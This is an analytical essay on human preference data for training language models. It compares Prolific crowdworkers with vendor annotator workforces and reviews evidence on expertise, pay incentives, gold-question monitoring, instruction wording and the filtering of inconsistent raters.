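Some researchers have used Prolific to make feedback less dependent on a narrow group. The best-known example is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Kirk and colleagues. They recruited 1,500 people, asked them about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, and had them talk to 21 models and rate the replies. This produced 8,011 conversations, many of them about values or controversial subjects. The participants included census-matched samples from Britain and the United States, as well as people from other countries.

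Kirk and colleagues describe participants from 75 countries, about twice as many as Prolific supports. These are countries of birth, and participants lived in roughly half as many. An engineer born in Lagos who lives in Toronto makes the sample more varied, but may not judge a reply as an engineer living in Lagos would. Residents of Britain and the United States were still heavily overrepresented relative to the world's population, as were people comfortable with English, the language of almost all the conversations.

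In the second part of *REALITYTEST*, 784 Prolific participants from 49 countries wrote or spoke questions in English, Spanish, Mandarin, Hindi or French. They supplied test questions rather than preferences between answers, but their recruitment shows that a Prolific sample need not be limited to English speakers.

PRISM's broad sample does not match an annotator workforce, because PRISM was meant to capture disagreement among many kinds of people, whereas OpenAI's screening tended to remove it. PRISM is still useful for studying annotators because it links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. A researcher who knew that a vendor's annotators were mostly American graduates could check whether the American graduates in PRISM rated replies differently from everyone else, but could not use PRISM to estimate the preferences of graduates living in Dhaka.

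### How far the pools overlap

Prolific members who label data for an AI developer are professional annotators for the length of that project, and Prolific is their vendor. In *Human feedback for responsible AI*, Prolific offers to find the annotators, check their work and run the whole project for the customer. Eckman and colleagues, one of whom works for Prolific, list the company alongside Scale AI and Surge AI as a source of crowdworkers who label training data.

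Prolific's sales page for RLHF offers preference data for training reward models and displays the names of Google, Stanford, Hugging Face and Ai2, a non-profit AI laboratory, but a name alone doesn't show what the customer bought. According to the page, Prolific cut the time Ai2 needed to collect human data for models that handle both images and text from weeks to hours. That is evidence that Prolific members' work has gone into trained models, but the data may not have been preferences. In another case study, on Prolific's resources page, an unnamed AI company found 7,200 skilled taskers through the platform for an evaluation of emotion in several languages. It is unclear whether the company trained a model on the results.

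Many ordinary members have probably had some experience of judging models. If HUMAINE's participants came from Prolific's own panel, they were more than a tenth of its active members at the time. But they made only about four comparisons each, just over 100,000 in total, which is far less than someone would do in months of work for a vendor. The 13,000 members who had passed Prolific's test of AI evaluation skills by April 2026 have probably done more. They made up about 5% of the active pool, so a random draw of 300 active members would have included about 16 of them. A default sample could contain more if AI taskers use the site more often, or fewer if they are too busy with specialist work.

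*Pushback in a Haystack* goes further and says that many Prolific crowdworkers are experienced annotators for AI evaluation and data creation. The researchers raise this as a limitation, because such people may read model responses more carefully than the students they were standing in for. That experience would be an advantage in a study of annotators. The researchers know the platform, so their remark deserves some weight. But they give no count, and they asked participants only about education and familiarity with the topics, so the remark can't be used to estimate how many people in their sample had done such work.

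None of this shows that the same people work for both Prolific and other vendors. Prolific claimed in *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes* that it neither shares its participants with other panels nor relies on theirs, but participants can still open accounts elsewhere on their own. Some probably do, given the overlaps already described in the American workforce and among Anthropic's select workers. Neither case involved Prolific, so the number of people who work both there and for another vendor is unknown.

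Even an exact count of the people in both pools would be easy to misread, because the pools differ in size. Suppose that 10,000 people belonged both to Prolific's active pool of 330,000 and to a vendor workforce of 40,000. A quarter of the vendor's annotators would then be on Prolific, but they would make up only 3% of its active pool, so a typical Prolific sample would include few of them. To find them, a researcher would have to screen participants using either Prolific's filters for task experience or their own questions.

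Such questions should ask about the work, not the client. According to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, job postings for AI training usually don't reveal which developer is hiring, and workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. A worker might be unable or unwilling to say whether they labelled data for OpenAI, but could probably say how many hours they spent comparing model responses in the past year.

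The table compares the Prolific samples with the best-documented workforces. "Unknown" means no published figure covers the whole group, although a particular study may have recorded a figure for part of it.

| Group | Countries | Education | Annotation experience | Basis of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, default | About 40 | Unknown | Mixed; shares unknown | Identity and attention checks, then first to take a place |
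| Prolific, census-matched | Usually Britain or the US | Unknown | Mixed; shares unknown | Same checks, then population quotas |
| Prolific, filtered (English speakers in *Pushback in a Haystack*) | US | Lower than the study's German and Chinese speakers | At least ten submissions of any kind; AI work unknown | First language, residence and approval rate |
| Prolific AI taskers | Unknown | Unknown | Amount unknown | Tests of annotation skills |
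| Prolific domain experts | Unknown | Varies by field | Unknown | Skills tests and credentials |
| OpenAI contractors, 2022 | Mostly US and Southeast Asia | 89% graduates, from 19 replies | Full-time on the project; earlier work unknown | Agreement with researchers, written replies and sensitivity to harm |
| Anthropic select workers, 2022 | US for Mechanical Turk; unknown for Upwork | 71% graduates | Strong record on Mechanical Turk; unknown for Upwork | Quality of their conversations with the model |
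| Outlier annotators, 2025 | US only in the survey | 84% graduates | Active annotators; 54% under 20 hours a week | Vendor's own process; pass rate unknown |

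## Does expertise change which response people prefer?

Researchers call annotators experts for several reasons. Some annotators know the subject, like a pharmacist who notices that a dose is ten times too high. Some are skilled at applying a labelling guideline, so they judge the hundredth response by the same rules as the first, even rules they disagree with. Others have long practice at judging model output and may quickly spot an invented reference or a confident paragraph with no content. A pharmacist on her first day as an annotator has only her knowledge of medicines, while a generalist who has spent two years on Outlier may be very good at the other two skills but know nothing about medicines.

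Most studies choose their experts by degree or occupation, not by training in annotation. But a vendor's generalists probably differ from ordinary Prolific workers more in how much they have practised labelling under review than in what they know about medicine. Comparing people with and without a qualification is therefore no substitute for comparing a vendor's workforce with Prolific's, which none of the studies below does. They can still show which judgments a particular kind of expertise affects, and by how much.

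### Answers with planted mistakes

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether people notice that a fluent answer is wrong. They used 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, coding and creative writing. GPT-4 wrote a correct answer to each question and five flawed ones, each with a different flaw: one minor factual error, several minor errors, several major errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Some of the major errors were absurd, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. GPT-4 wrote each answer at about 100 words and again at about 50, making 12 versions per question. The researchers edited any answer that lacked the intended flaw.

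The crowd raters were 377 Americans on Mechanical Turk, not Prolific, each with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%. They judged all 5,280 pairings, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200 under the same instructions. The experts needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The questions required no special knowledge, so the study did not test knowledge of a subject, and it did not select experts for annotation skill or practice. Many Outlier annotators would also qualify as experts if their degrees came from English-speaking countries.

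Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. The expected score of answer A against answer B, counting a win as 1 and a tie as a half, is

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one Bradley-Terry point. When asked about accuracy alone, the crowd raters put short answers with several major errors at 955 and correct short answers at 963. A gap of 8 gives the correct answer an expected score of 51%, hardly better than a coin toss. The experts put the same two versions at 787 and 1040, which gives the correct answer an expected score of 81%.

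On overall quality, the crowd rated long answers with several major errors above short correct ones, by 1025 to 970, whereas the experts preferred the short correct answers by 1029 to 892. Carelessness can't easily explain this difference, because random choices weaken a preference but don't reverse it. The crowd probably gave more weight to length than to truth. Carelessness could explain the crowd's narrow gap on accuracy, because random choices pull all ratings towards the middle. The expert ratings are imprecise, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, but the experts' 253-point gap on accuracy is probably too large to be chance.

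The difference may come from how carefully the experts read rather than from their education. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowd raters could submit after 20 seconds, and doubting Floga doesn't require a master's degree.

The result may also be out of date, because GPT-4 made these mistakes on request in 2023 and current models are more likely to make errors that an ordinary reader would miss. Later studies compared experts with the public on newer models' answers, but those described below did not plant errors in matched answers, so they don't show whether today's crowdworkers would still rate the two short versions as nearly equal.

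### Medicine and law

Ordinary readers could easily miss a mistake in a medical answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated commercial models' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople gave every model similarly favourable ratings. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians thought those answers were more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them accurate.

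This is weak evidence that physicians and laypeople would choose different answers. Fifteen people is a very small sample, and the two groups rated different things. Physicians judged accuracy and potential harm, among other qualities, while laypeople judged qualities such as trust and ease of understanding. An answer can be easy to read and medically poor. In a preference task, a layperson would have to weigh all these qualities in a single choice, probably without being able to judge accuracy.

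The evidence from law has a similar gap. Participants in *Objection Overruled!* (2024) were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source of either. The model's advice scored 72 on an index of reading difficulty and the lawyers' scored 57, so participants weren't simply choosing the easier text. The researchers suggest that lawyers tend to hedge and present both sides. Another lawyer might see that caution as a strength, but the participants were lay people, so the experiment can't show whether lawyers would have chosen differently.

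### MultiPref: specialists and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

MultiPref, a public dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, allows a more direct test. It contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) report in *ResponseRank* that 227 people annotated the data, with two ordinary crowdworkers and two people with a relevant graduate degree judging each pair. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject. Each annotator compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*). Researchers who use the data don't always separate the two groups. For example, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) counts the four judgments as equal votes.

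Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, did separate them. This preprint by an independent researcher concentrates on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, so a relevant degree did not give them a common standard. (*Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies the causes of such disagreements, which come later.)

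The 9.2% figure does not show that expertise changes preferences, because two pairs from the same group would sometimes disagree too. If experts and crowdworkers were exactly alike, nobody chose a tie, and each person independently picked the better response 82% of the time, two unanimous pairs would name opposite winners in about 9% of cases, close to what Jha found. It would help to know whether an expert and a crowdworker disagree more often than two crowdworkers do, but Jha gives no disagreement rate for two crowdworkers.

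Jha's second dataset suggests that ordinary disagreement could account for much of the difference. It comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark for which both its creators and recruited experts judged model answers. Across 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. So two groups chosen for their competence disagreed this way about as often as MultiPref's specialists and crowdworkers did, though on different questions.

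There is also some evidence of a systematic difference between the two groups. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons. When a model's verdict didn't depend on the order of the responses, it agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. If the groups differed only by chance, the models should have agreed with both equally often. But the difference fell to between 2 and 4 points when Jha included all the sampled comparisons, and for two of the three models it was then not statistically distinguishable from zero.

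The six models ranked in the same order with either group's labels, and their win rates changed by less than three percentage points. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, switching groups would change at least one position 86% of the time. Crowdworkers therefore seem adequate for deciding which of a few clearly different models people prefer, but less so for separating closely matched models or labelling a particular pair of responses. Jha suspects that reward models also learn the difference between the groups, but didn't train one to test this. Training on thousands of comparisons would average out much of the random disagreement, but a reward model would still learn any consistent difference between the groups' preferences.

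### Writing, tone and images

In creative writing, trained readers and general readers can have opposite preferences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared how 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes and 516 general readers chose between passages by human writers and by AI. When the AI was prompted but not further trained on an author's books, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality (below one favours the human writer). The general readers preferred the AI's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82, and chose it in 50–62% of trials depending on the model.

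The general readers had all been to college, so higher education alone did not give them the trained readers' taste. Most annotators on Outlier have degrees too, but that is no reason to assume they judge prose like people with a degree in creative writing. The trained readers also agreed with each other more about quality, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, which is barely above chance.

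Earlier research on AI fiction found a similar split, but the two groups often judged different texts. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists studies in which average readers favoured AI texts and others in which literary experts favoured human ones. Both expert studies it lists compared AI with professional writers, while one of the studies with average readers compared it with average writers. Differences in the quality of the human writing may therefore explain part of the apparent disagreement.

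Which group a developer should ask depends on whether the stories are meant to please most users or a literary editor.

People with training can agree closely about a reply's emotional effect. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 when they rated how far replies soothed the user, while pairs of laypeople reached 0.27. The experts also found some qualities hard to judge. On whether replies endorsed what the user had said or done, their kappa was 0.40, compared with 0.08 for laypeople.

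*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of conversations where experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% depends partly on how many crowdworkers read each conversation, since a larger group is more likely to include one unusual opinion. But the absence of such disagreements among the experts is hard to explain unless they understood the categories more similarly than the crowdworkers did.

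Both studies of emotional support asked people to describe a reply, not to choose the one they would rather receive. A user may like a reply even when an expert correctly recognises it as mere flattery. Experts can therefore help a developer judge whether a reply is good support, but they can't decide for the user which reply is comforting.

In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had both Prolific workers and people with experience in visual design judge their image generator, which adapts to a user's taste. Judges saw pictures that a user had liked, then chose which of two new images suited that user better. The 15 people with design experience chose PrefGen's image over each rival's more than 63% of the time. The 50 Prolific workers did so between 79% and 97% of the time, depending on the rival, across 900 comparisons. Both groups favoured PrefGen, but the margins were wider on Prolific,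 so a researcher could have relied on the Prolific workers to learn which system the designers preferred, but not by how much.

Mo and colleagues suggest that Prolific workers relied more on obvious cues, such as colour, and judged by first impressions. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The wider margins also don't show that Prolific workers were better at the task, because neither study checked the answers against what the user would have chosen. In a separate test with known answers, ten experts picked the image that a real user preferred 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 99% of the time with simulated users, whose tastes followed fixed lists of likes and dislikes. Knowledge of design apparently helps people recognise a consistent style, but does little to help them predict a real user's less consistent tastes.

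### Following a guideline and practising on model output

Skill with guidelines is closer to what vendors train and check. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to sort uses of "they" on Reddit into three categories: plural, generic singular ("anyone who lost their keys") and singular for a specific person. Participants read a 250-word explanation, saw ten examples and then classified 48 comments each. Guessing would have been right about 33% of the time. Prolific workers who listed English language among their skills were right 68.5% of the time, and those without that background were right 69.0% of the time. Local linguistics students scored 80.8%, but there were only seven of them, and their lead over the Prolific workers was not statistically significant.

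The Prolific scores may be nearly identical because the "English language" filter failed to pick out linguists, since anyone who felt good at English could have ticked the box. Hartmann thinks this more likely than the alternative, that linguistics doesn't help with this task. A study that relies on such a filter may therefore report that expertise makes no difference when it had few experts. Filters based on checked credentials, such as the medical licences Prolific verifies, should avoid this problem.

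Subject knowledge can even interfere with applying a guideline. Hartmann's instructions classified "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants called them generic, perhaps because the definitions or their own education suggested it. Hartmann concluded that the instructions were inconsistent and revised them. An annotator working for a developer would usually have to follow the rule until someone changed it. (The effect was small: accepting "generic" for these items raised the average score of the better-performing annotators by about one percentage point.)

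Giving people a guideline doesn't ensure that they will apply it as experienced coders would. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers and a separate group of human coders labelled texts using the same codebook. The crowdworkers agreed with the coders less often than the coders agreed with one another, both on tasks the coders found easy to label consistently and on harder ones. This could be due to inattention rather than lack of skill, although the researchers blocked copying and pasting and checked the quality of the work. The task was also classification, so the result is weak evidence of how the crowdworkers would choose between two acceptable answers.

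Practice at judging model output is the least studied of these advantages. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) showed people pairs of texts, one by a human and one by a model, and asked which was AI-written and which was easier to read. Some participants received feedback on their guesses and learned to recognise AI writing, but both groups still found the AI text more readable in about 70% of pairs, with no significant difference between them. A vendor's annotator has much longer to tire of a model's habits, and may work for reviewers who criticise some of them, so this short experiment can't rule out a change in preferences over months of work.

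### When to expect a difference

Subject knowledge should matter most when one of two responses contains a factual error that an ordinary reader would miss. Suppose the long answer about the wine stain recommends chlorine bleach for a wool carpet. A textile conservator would reject it because bleach damages wool. Someone who didn't know this might choose it for its detail, as the Mechanical Turk workers apparently did with long, inaccurate answers. If both answers were sound, the choice would be about length and layout, and the conservator's preference would count no more than anyone else's.

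An overall agreement rate can hide such differences. Suppose that 10% of comparisons depend on an error only specialists notice, and that specialists choose the correct response in 90% of these and generalists in 45%. If the groups choose alike on everything else, their overall rates of choosing the correct response differ by only 4.5 percentage points. But a reward model trained on the generalists' choices would learn to slightly favour the wrong response in the comparisons that depend on such an error. Researchers testing whether Prolific workers can replace specialists should therefore report results for those comparisons separately.

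Everyday prompts often go to generalists, so subject knowledge gives little reason to expect professional annotators and Prolific workers to prefer different responses. Guidelines are a stronger reason to expect a difference. For example, if a guideline tells annotators to prefer the shorter of two equally useful answers, a trained generalist would choose the two-sentence reply about the carpet whatever their own taste. A Prolific worker without the guideline might choose the page of numbered steps.

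## Do pay, monitoring and instructions change the judgments?

A guideline changes judgments only if annotators make the effort to apply it. Prolific workers and vendors' annotators have different incentives to do so, because they find work, get paid and lose work in different ways.

### The two jobs, step by step

A comparison task on Prolific can take just minutes. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recruited 90 workers, who each judged only nine pairs of responses, choosing the safer response in each pair. Everyone received a fixed payment, and workers who answered certain check questions correctly received a bonus of half that amount.

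A fixed payment rewards speed. A worker who finishes a $2 task in the expected ten minutes earns $12 an hour, and one who finishes in five earns $24. The main deterrents to rushing are the automatic speed check, where a researcher uses it, and the risk that the researcher will reject the work, which costs the worker the fee and lowers their approval rate.

A vendor's annotators usually have more to do before they earn anything than Prolific workers do, because they have to pass an assessment, learn a project's guidelines and sometimes wait for tasks. If an annotator spends five unpaid hours on this and then works 20 hours at $15 an hour, they have averaged $12 an hour. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but rewards working slowly, so a vendor that uses it needs time limits or reviewers who notice slow work. Some professional annotators have had an incentive to rush, such as the early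 Mechanical Turk workers whom Anthropic paid by the task.

Unpaid waiting seems to be common. The Alphabet Workers Union-CWA, a trade union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. The median respondent earned $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid for time when they had no tasks. Both groups campaign for workers, so they had an interest in the results, as Scale AI did in its survey of Outlier. People with grievances may also have been more willing to answer. The figures are therefore better evidence that poor conditions exist than of how common they are. The term "data workers" also covers more jobs than comparing model responses.

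The union's median is far below the $50–75 an hour that Labelbox reports for its domain experts, but both figures could be accurate because they describe different people. An ordinary American data worker earning $15 an hour makes only slightly more than the $12 that researchers paid Prolific workers in the text-labelling study mentioned earlier, and unpaid waiting could cancel the difference.

The two jobs probably differ more in what a careless worker stands to lose. Suppose that careless work carries a 5% risk of detection in either job. The Prolific worker risks a $2 payment, so the expected loss is 10 cents plus some damage to their approval rate. An annotator who earns $300 a week from a vendor risks losing that income until they find other work. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have made almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained about people who cheat and then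 protest when the platform removes them without pay. This is only an anecdote, but researchers running a one-off study can't punish carelessness by removing someone from ongoing work.

Annotators with more to lose have a stronger reason to read both responses, but also to work out what the reviewer likes and choose that.

### Why a developer can't simply pay for care

Economists call this a principal-agent problem: one party pays another for something it can't observe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply the idea to preference data. In their model, an annotator chooses η, the share of comparisons they judge carefully, from 0 to 1. The two sides' benefits are

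annotator's benefit = G(pay) − E(η)

company's benefit = μ(η) − pay

G is the value of money to the annotator, E is the cost of effort and μ is the value of careful work to the company. Effort becomes no cheaper as care increases, so going from 95% to 96% costs the annotator at least as much as going from 50% to 51%. If pay doesn't depend on η, the annotator does best by choosing zero. (The model leaves out pride in the work, which presumably keeps many real annotators well above that.)

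When the annotator is careful, they choose response A with probability p, which is close to 1 if A is plainly better and close to 0.5 if opinion is divided. Otherwise they toss a coin. The result is

probability of choosing A = ηp + (1 − η)/2

The company sees which answer an annotator chose, but not how carefully they read. If one answer gives the right dose of a medicine and the other gives ten times too much, choosing the second suggests carelessness. But if 60% of careful people would choose a long answer about a wine stain over a short one, someone who chooses the short one may have read both carefully.

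### Checking against an expert, or against the same annotator

Vendors can have an expert relabel some of an annotator's comparisons. Under the model, the two agree with probability

agreement with expert = (1 + cη)/2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), and q is the expert's own probability of choosing A. The multiplier c is large only when both people have clear preferences and usually favour the same response.

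Alternatively, the vendor can slip some comparisons in twice and count how often the annotator repeats the same choice:

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

Here δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time. Other people's tastes don't enter the formula.

The table compares an annotator who is always careful with one who is careful 80% of the time. The annotator and the expert each favour the same response with 95% probability on the clear pairs and 60% on the contested pairs. For repeated pairs, δ is 0.02, a value Liu and colleagues use in their simulations. The last column gives the approximate number of checks needed to tell the two annotators apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

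| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear pairs | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Expert, contested pairs | 52.0% | 51.6% | 170,000 |
| Repeated pairs | 99.0% | 89.2% | 60 |

Real datasets mix clear and contested pairs. Liu and colleagues used preference models to estimate p in four public preference datasets, then calculated how many expert checks each would require. For three of them, even an ideal test based on the true probabilities needed 100 to 500 checks per annotator. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly assessment could require an expert to redo a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

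These formulas are derived from the model and the dataset figures are calculated, so neither comes from observing annotators under review. The results depend heavily on the assumption that careless annotators choose at random. A real annotator in a hurry may instead always pick the longer response, and would pass a repeated-question check perfectly by making the same choice both times.

Expert checks can also reward annotators for guessing the expert's taste instead of reporting their own. Suppose an annotator prefers short answers 90% of the time, while the expert prefers long ones 90% of the time. Then c is −0.64, and a careful, honest annotator agrees with the expert on only 18% of comparisons. Tossing a coin would raise this to 50%, and guessing the expert's taste would raise it further. This incentive is useful if annotators are supposed to apply the designers' judgment, as in the role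 Coyne calls extension, but it corrupts the data if the developer wants to know what annotators themselves like, even when everyone works hard.

### Bonuses, sliding pay and the threat of rejection

Liu and colleagues then ask whether the company should pay a bonus to everyone whose monitoring score is above a threshold or make pay rise steadily with the score. They compare each scheme with an ideal one in which the company observes care directly. They prove that as the number of checked items, n, grows, the company's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and 1/n with steadily rising pay. At those rates, going from 25 checks to 100 cuts the loss to about 42% of its original size with a bonus and to 25% with steadily rising pay.

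The bonus does worse because annotators adjust their effort to the threshold. As the score becomes more precise, they can reduce their effort to just above what the threshold requires. The proof assumes that annotators dislike uncertain pay. If they cared only about their average earnings, a single check would be enough in principle, because the company could attach a very large payment to it.

In the same paper's simulations, repeated questions work better than expert checks, particularly on a dataset where most comparisons are close to even. The researchers chose the formulas for effort and the value of money themselves, so the simulations illustrate the theory but do not test whether annotators behave this way.

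Approving or rejecting work on Prolific resembles a bonus scheme, since everyone who meets the researcher's standard gets the same fee. A vendor that keeps or removes annotators also uses a threshold, but the annotators' future earnings are at stake. The model covers one contract for a fixed amount of work, so it can't be used to estimate how much more careful someone becomes when they might get another six months on a project. The prospect of continued work is arguably the most important difference between the two jobs, and neither of these papers measures its effect.

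### Gold questions, tested on Prolific

A gold question is an item whose correct answer the researcher has fixed in advance. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for a good one. The answer should be certain, because otherwise a wrong choice may be a difference of opinion. The question should also look like the others, because annotators who recognise the tests may concentrate only on those items. They recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred.

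The researchers use an existing reward model to find candidates for questions with a "correct" answer, selecting the pairs where it gives one response the highest probability of being preferred. For the 10% of pairs where the model was most certain, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets they examined. The method is cheap, but it can favour annotators who resemble earlier ones. If past annotators shared a bias towards confident answers, the model may have learned it, and the method may select pairs whose "correct" answer reflects that bias. The researchers suggest that human experts review the candidates, which would catch some of the biased pairs.

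In their experiment, half the 90 Prolific workers saw two gold questions that looked ordinary. The other half saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them to select a particular response to get the bonus. Surveys often use instructions like this to check attention. One of the added sentences told workers to select advice on humiliating a former partner online, although the task was to choose the safer response. A worker who read both responses properly but skimmed the added sentence would have failed the check.

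The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven questions:

| Type of check | Accuracy of workers who passed | Accuracy of workers who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Question with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the workers slightly better. The two differences are about four points apart, which is less than a third of a question per worker, since each of the seven questions is worth 14 points. With only 45 people in each group, chance could easily explain that gap.

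The experiment shows that workers who miss gold questions also tend to miss other questions with clear answers. A reward model was more than 90% confident about each of the seven other pairs, so the results provide little evidence of how well gold questions identify workers who judge tone or length carefully. The experiment also doesn't show that gold questions make people more careful, because every worker could earn the same bonus by passing and there was no comparison group without that incentive.

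### Instructions change the question

Two people can work equally hard and still disagree if only one of them has a guideline, as in the carpet example. Similarly, if a client wants its model to stay politically neutral, a professional annotator should reject a response that recommends a party, while a Prolific worker asked for their own preference may choose it. Reading more carefully won't make these two agree more often and may make them agree less, because each will apply their own standard more reliably.

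This difference doesn't match the two pools exactly. Liu, Cai and colleagues gave their Prolific workers a short rule, to choose the response less likely to harm or offend society, while Anthropic's early annotators relied on their own idea of helpfulness.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) provides some evidence of what instructions can do. To build a test for models that judge answers to questions about images, the researchers hired experts through Surge AI, offering $250 an hour. Three annotators judged whether each response was correct and, for general prompts, which of two responses was better. In pilot rounds, the annotators often disagreed. Some marked a response as wrong over details they couldn't determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

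The researchers revised the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. They explained what counted as an error of vision, reasoning or knowledge, and told annotators to penalise empty answers, such as describing a picture only as "a photo of a person". All three annotators then gave the same verdict on correctness in 75% of cases, up from 61%. Because the question was yes-or-no, this means that average agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 74% to 83%.

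For comparisons between two responses, the rate of what Yasunaga and colleagues call non-disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Annotators could pick either response or call a tie. If non-disagreement means that no two of the three annotators picked different winners, random choices would give a rate of about 0.56. The original 0.63 would then be a poor result for such highly paid experts, and the improvement would be substantial.

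But this compared pilot work with later work and was not a randomised experiment, so the annotators may have improved with practice, or the later items may have been easier. Part of the increase probably came from redefining the task. An annotator who still thought the liquid was oil now had to ignore that, so agreement could rise without anyone seeing the image more accurately. Raising agreement this way is legitimate for a benchmark, which needs stable answers. For the same reason, high agreement among a vendor's annotators may come from their instructions and not from shared tastes.

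In their final instructions, Yasunaga and colleagues asked annotators to look for major errors in each response before saying which was better. An annotator who has just noted a factual error may be less likely to prefer that response for its pleasant style. A Prolific study with only the question "Which do you prefer?" omits this step. Yasunaga and colleagues didn't test the step's effect, but a researcher comparing Prolific choices with their labels would have to allow for it.

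### The form of the question

Small changes in how a researcher asks a question can also change the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues review psychology experiments in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher score when they rated each separately. PRISM collected ratings, while reward models usually learn from choices. A difference between PRISM's participants and a vendor's annotators could therefore come from the question format even if the two groups had the same preferences.

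Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 281 cases in which the same person rated the harmfulness of two requests that meant the same thing. The ratings came from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored requests from 0 to 100. The two scores were within 15 points in 71% of cases, but differed by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded in different technical language.

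The researchers ran a small survey in which they changed only the surface wording of questions, such as asking how much people "like" an answer or how much they "prefer" it. About 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores. The researchers say that this wasn't a controlled experiment, and some of those annotators might have changed their scores even if the wording had stayed the same.

### What happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators?

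Some inconsistency is plainly noise. One PRISM participant, recruited through Prolific, gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where a participant had rated an identical exchange twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. But the researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how often participants changed their minds. Across all pairs of similar exchanges, the rate of inconsistency was between 20% and 55%, depending on which pairs the researchers counted.

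In their best-known result, they report that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of requests. This would be a strong argument for stricter quality control if the removed ratings were random, but whether they were depends on how the filter works.

The filter doesn't check whether people repeated their answers. The researchers first sorted requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, using three language models. For each annotator and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

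inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / variance expected from random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio near zero means the person gave similar scores to everything in the theme. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how widely the scores varied, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They then split the annotators at the median, so the filter removed half of them.

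A thoughtful annotator can fail this test. For example, someone who scores every request about weapons near 90 and every request about privacy near 30 has a ratio close to zero, so the filter would keep them. Another person might score requests by how much an answer would help someone do harm, and give scores from 10 to 90 within both themes. Their ratio would be close to 1, so the filter would remove them, even though they may have a good reason for every score.

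The annotators who passed also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than those who failed, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. It could equally mean that permissive people distinguish more finely between requests within a theme, in which case the filter removes a point of view. Age, politics, education and other traits predicted inconsistency poorly, so the filter probably doesn't remove a particular demographic group. It could still remove a point of view, because people in the same demographic group can disagree about harm.

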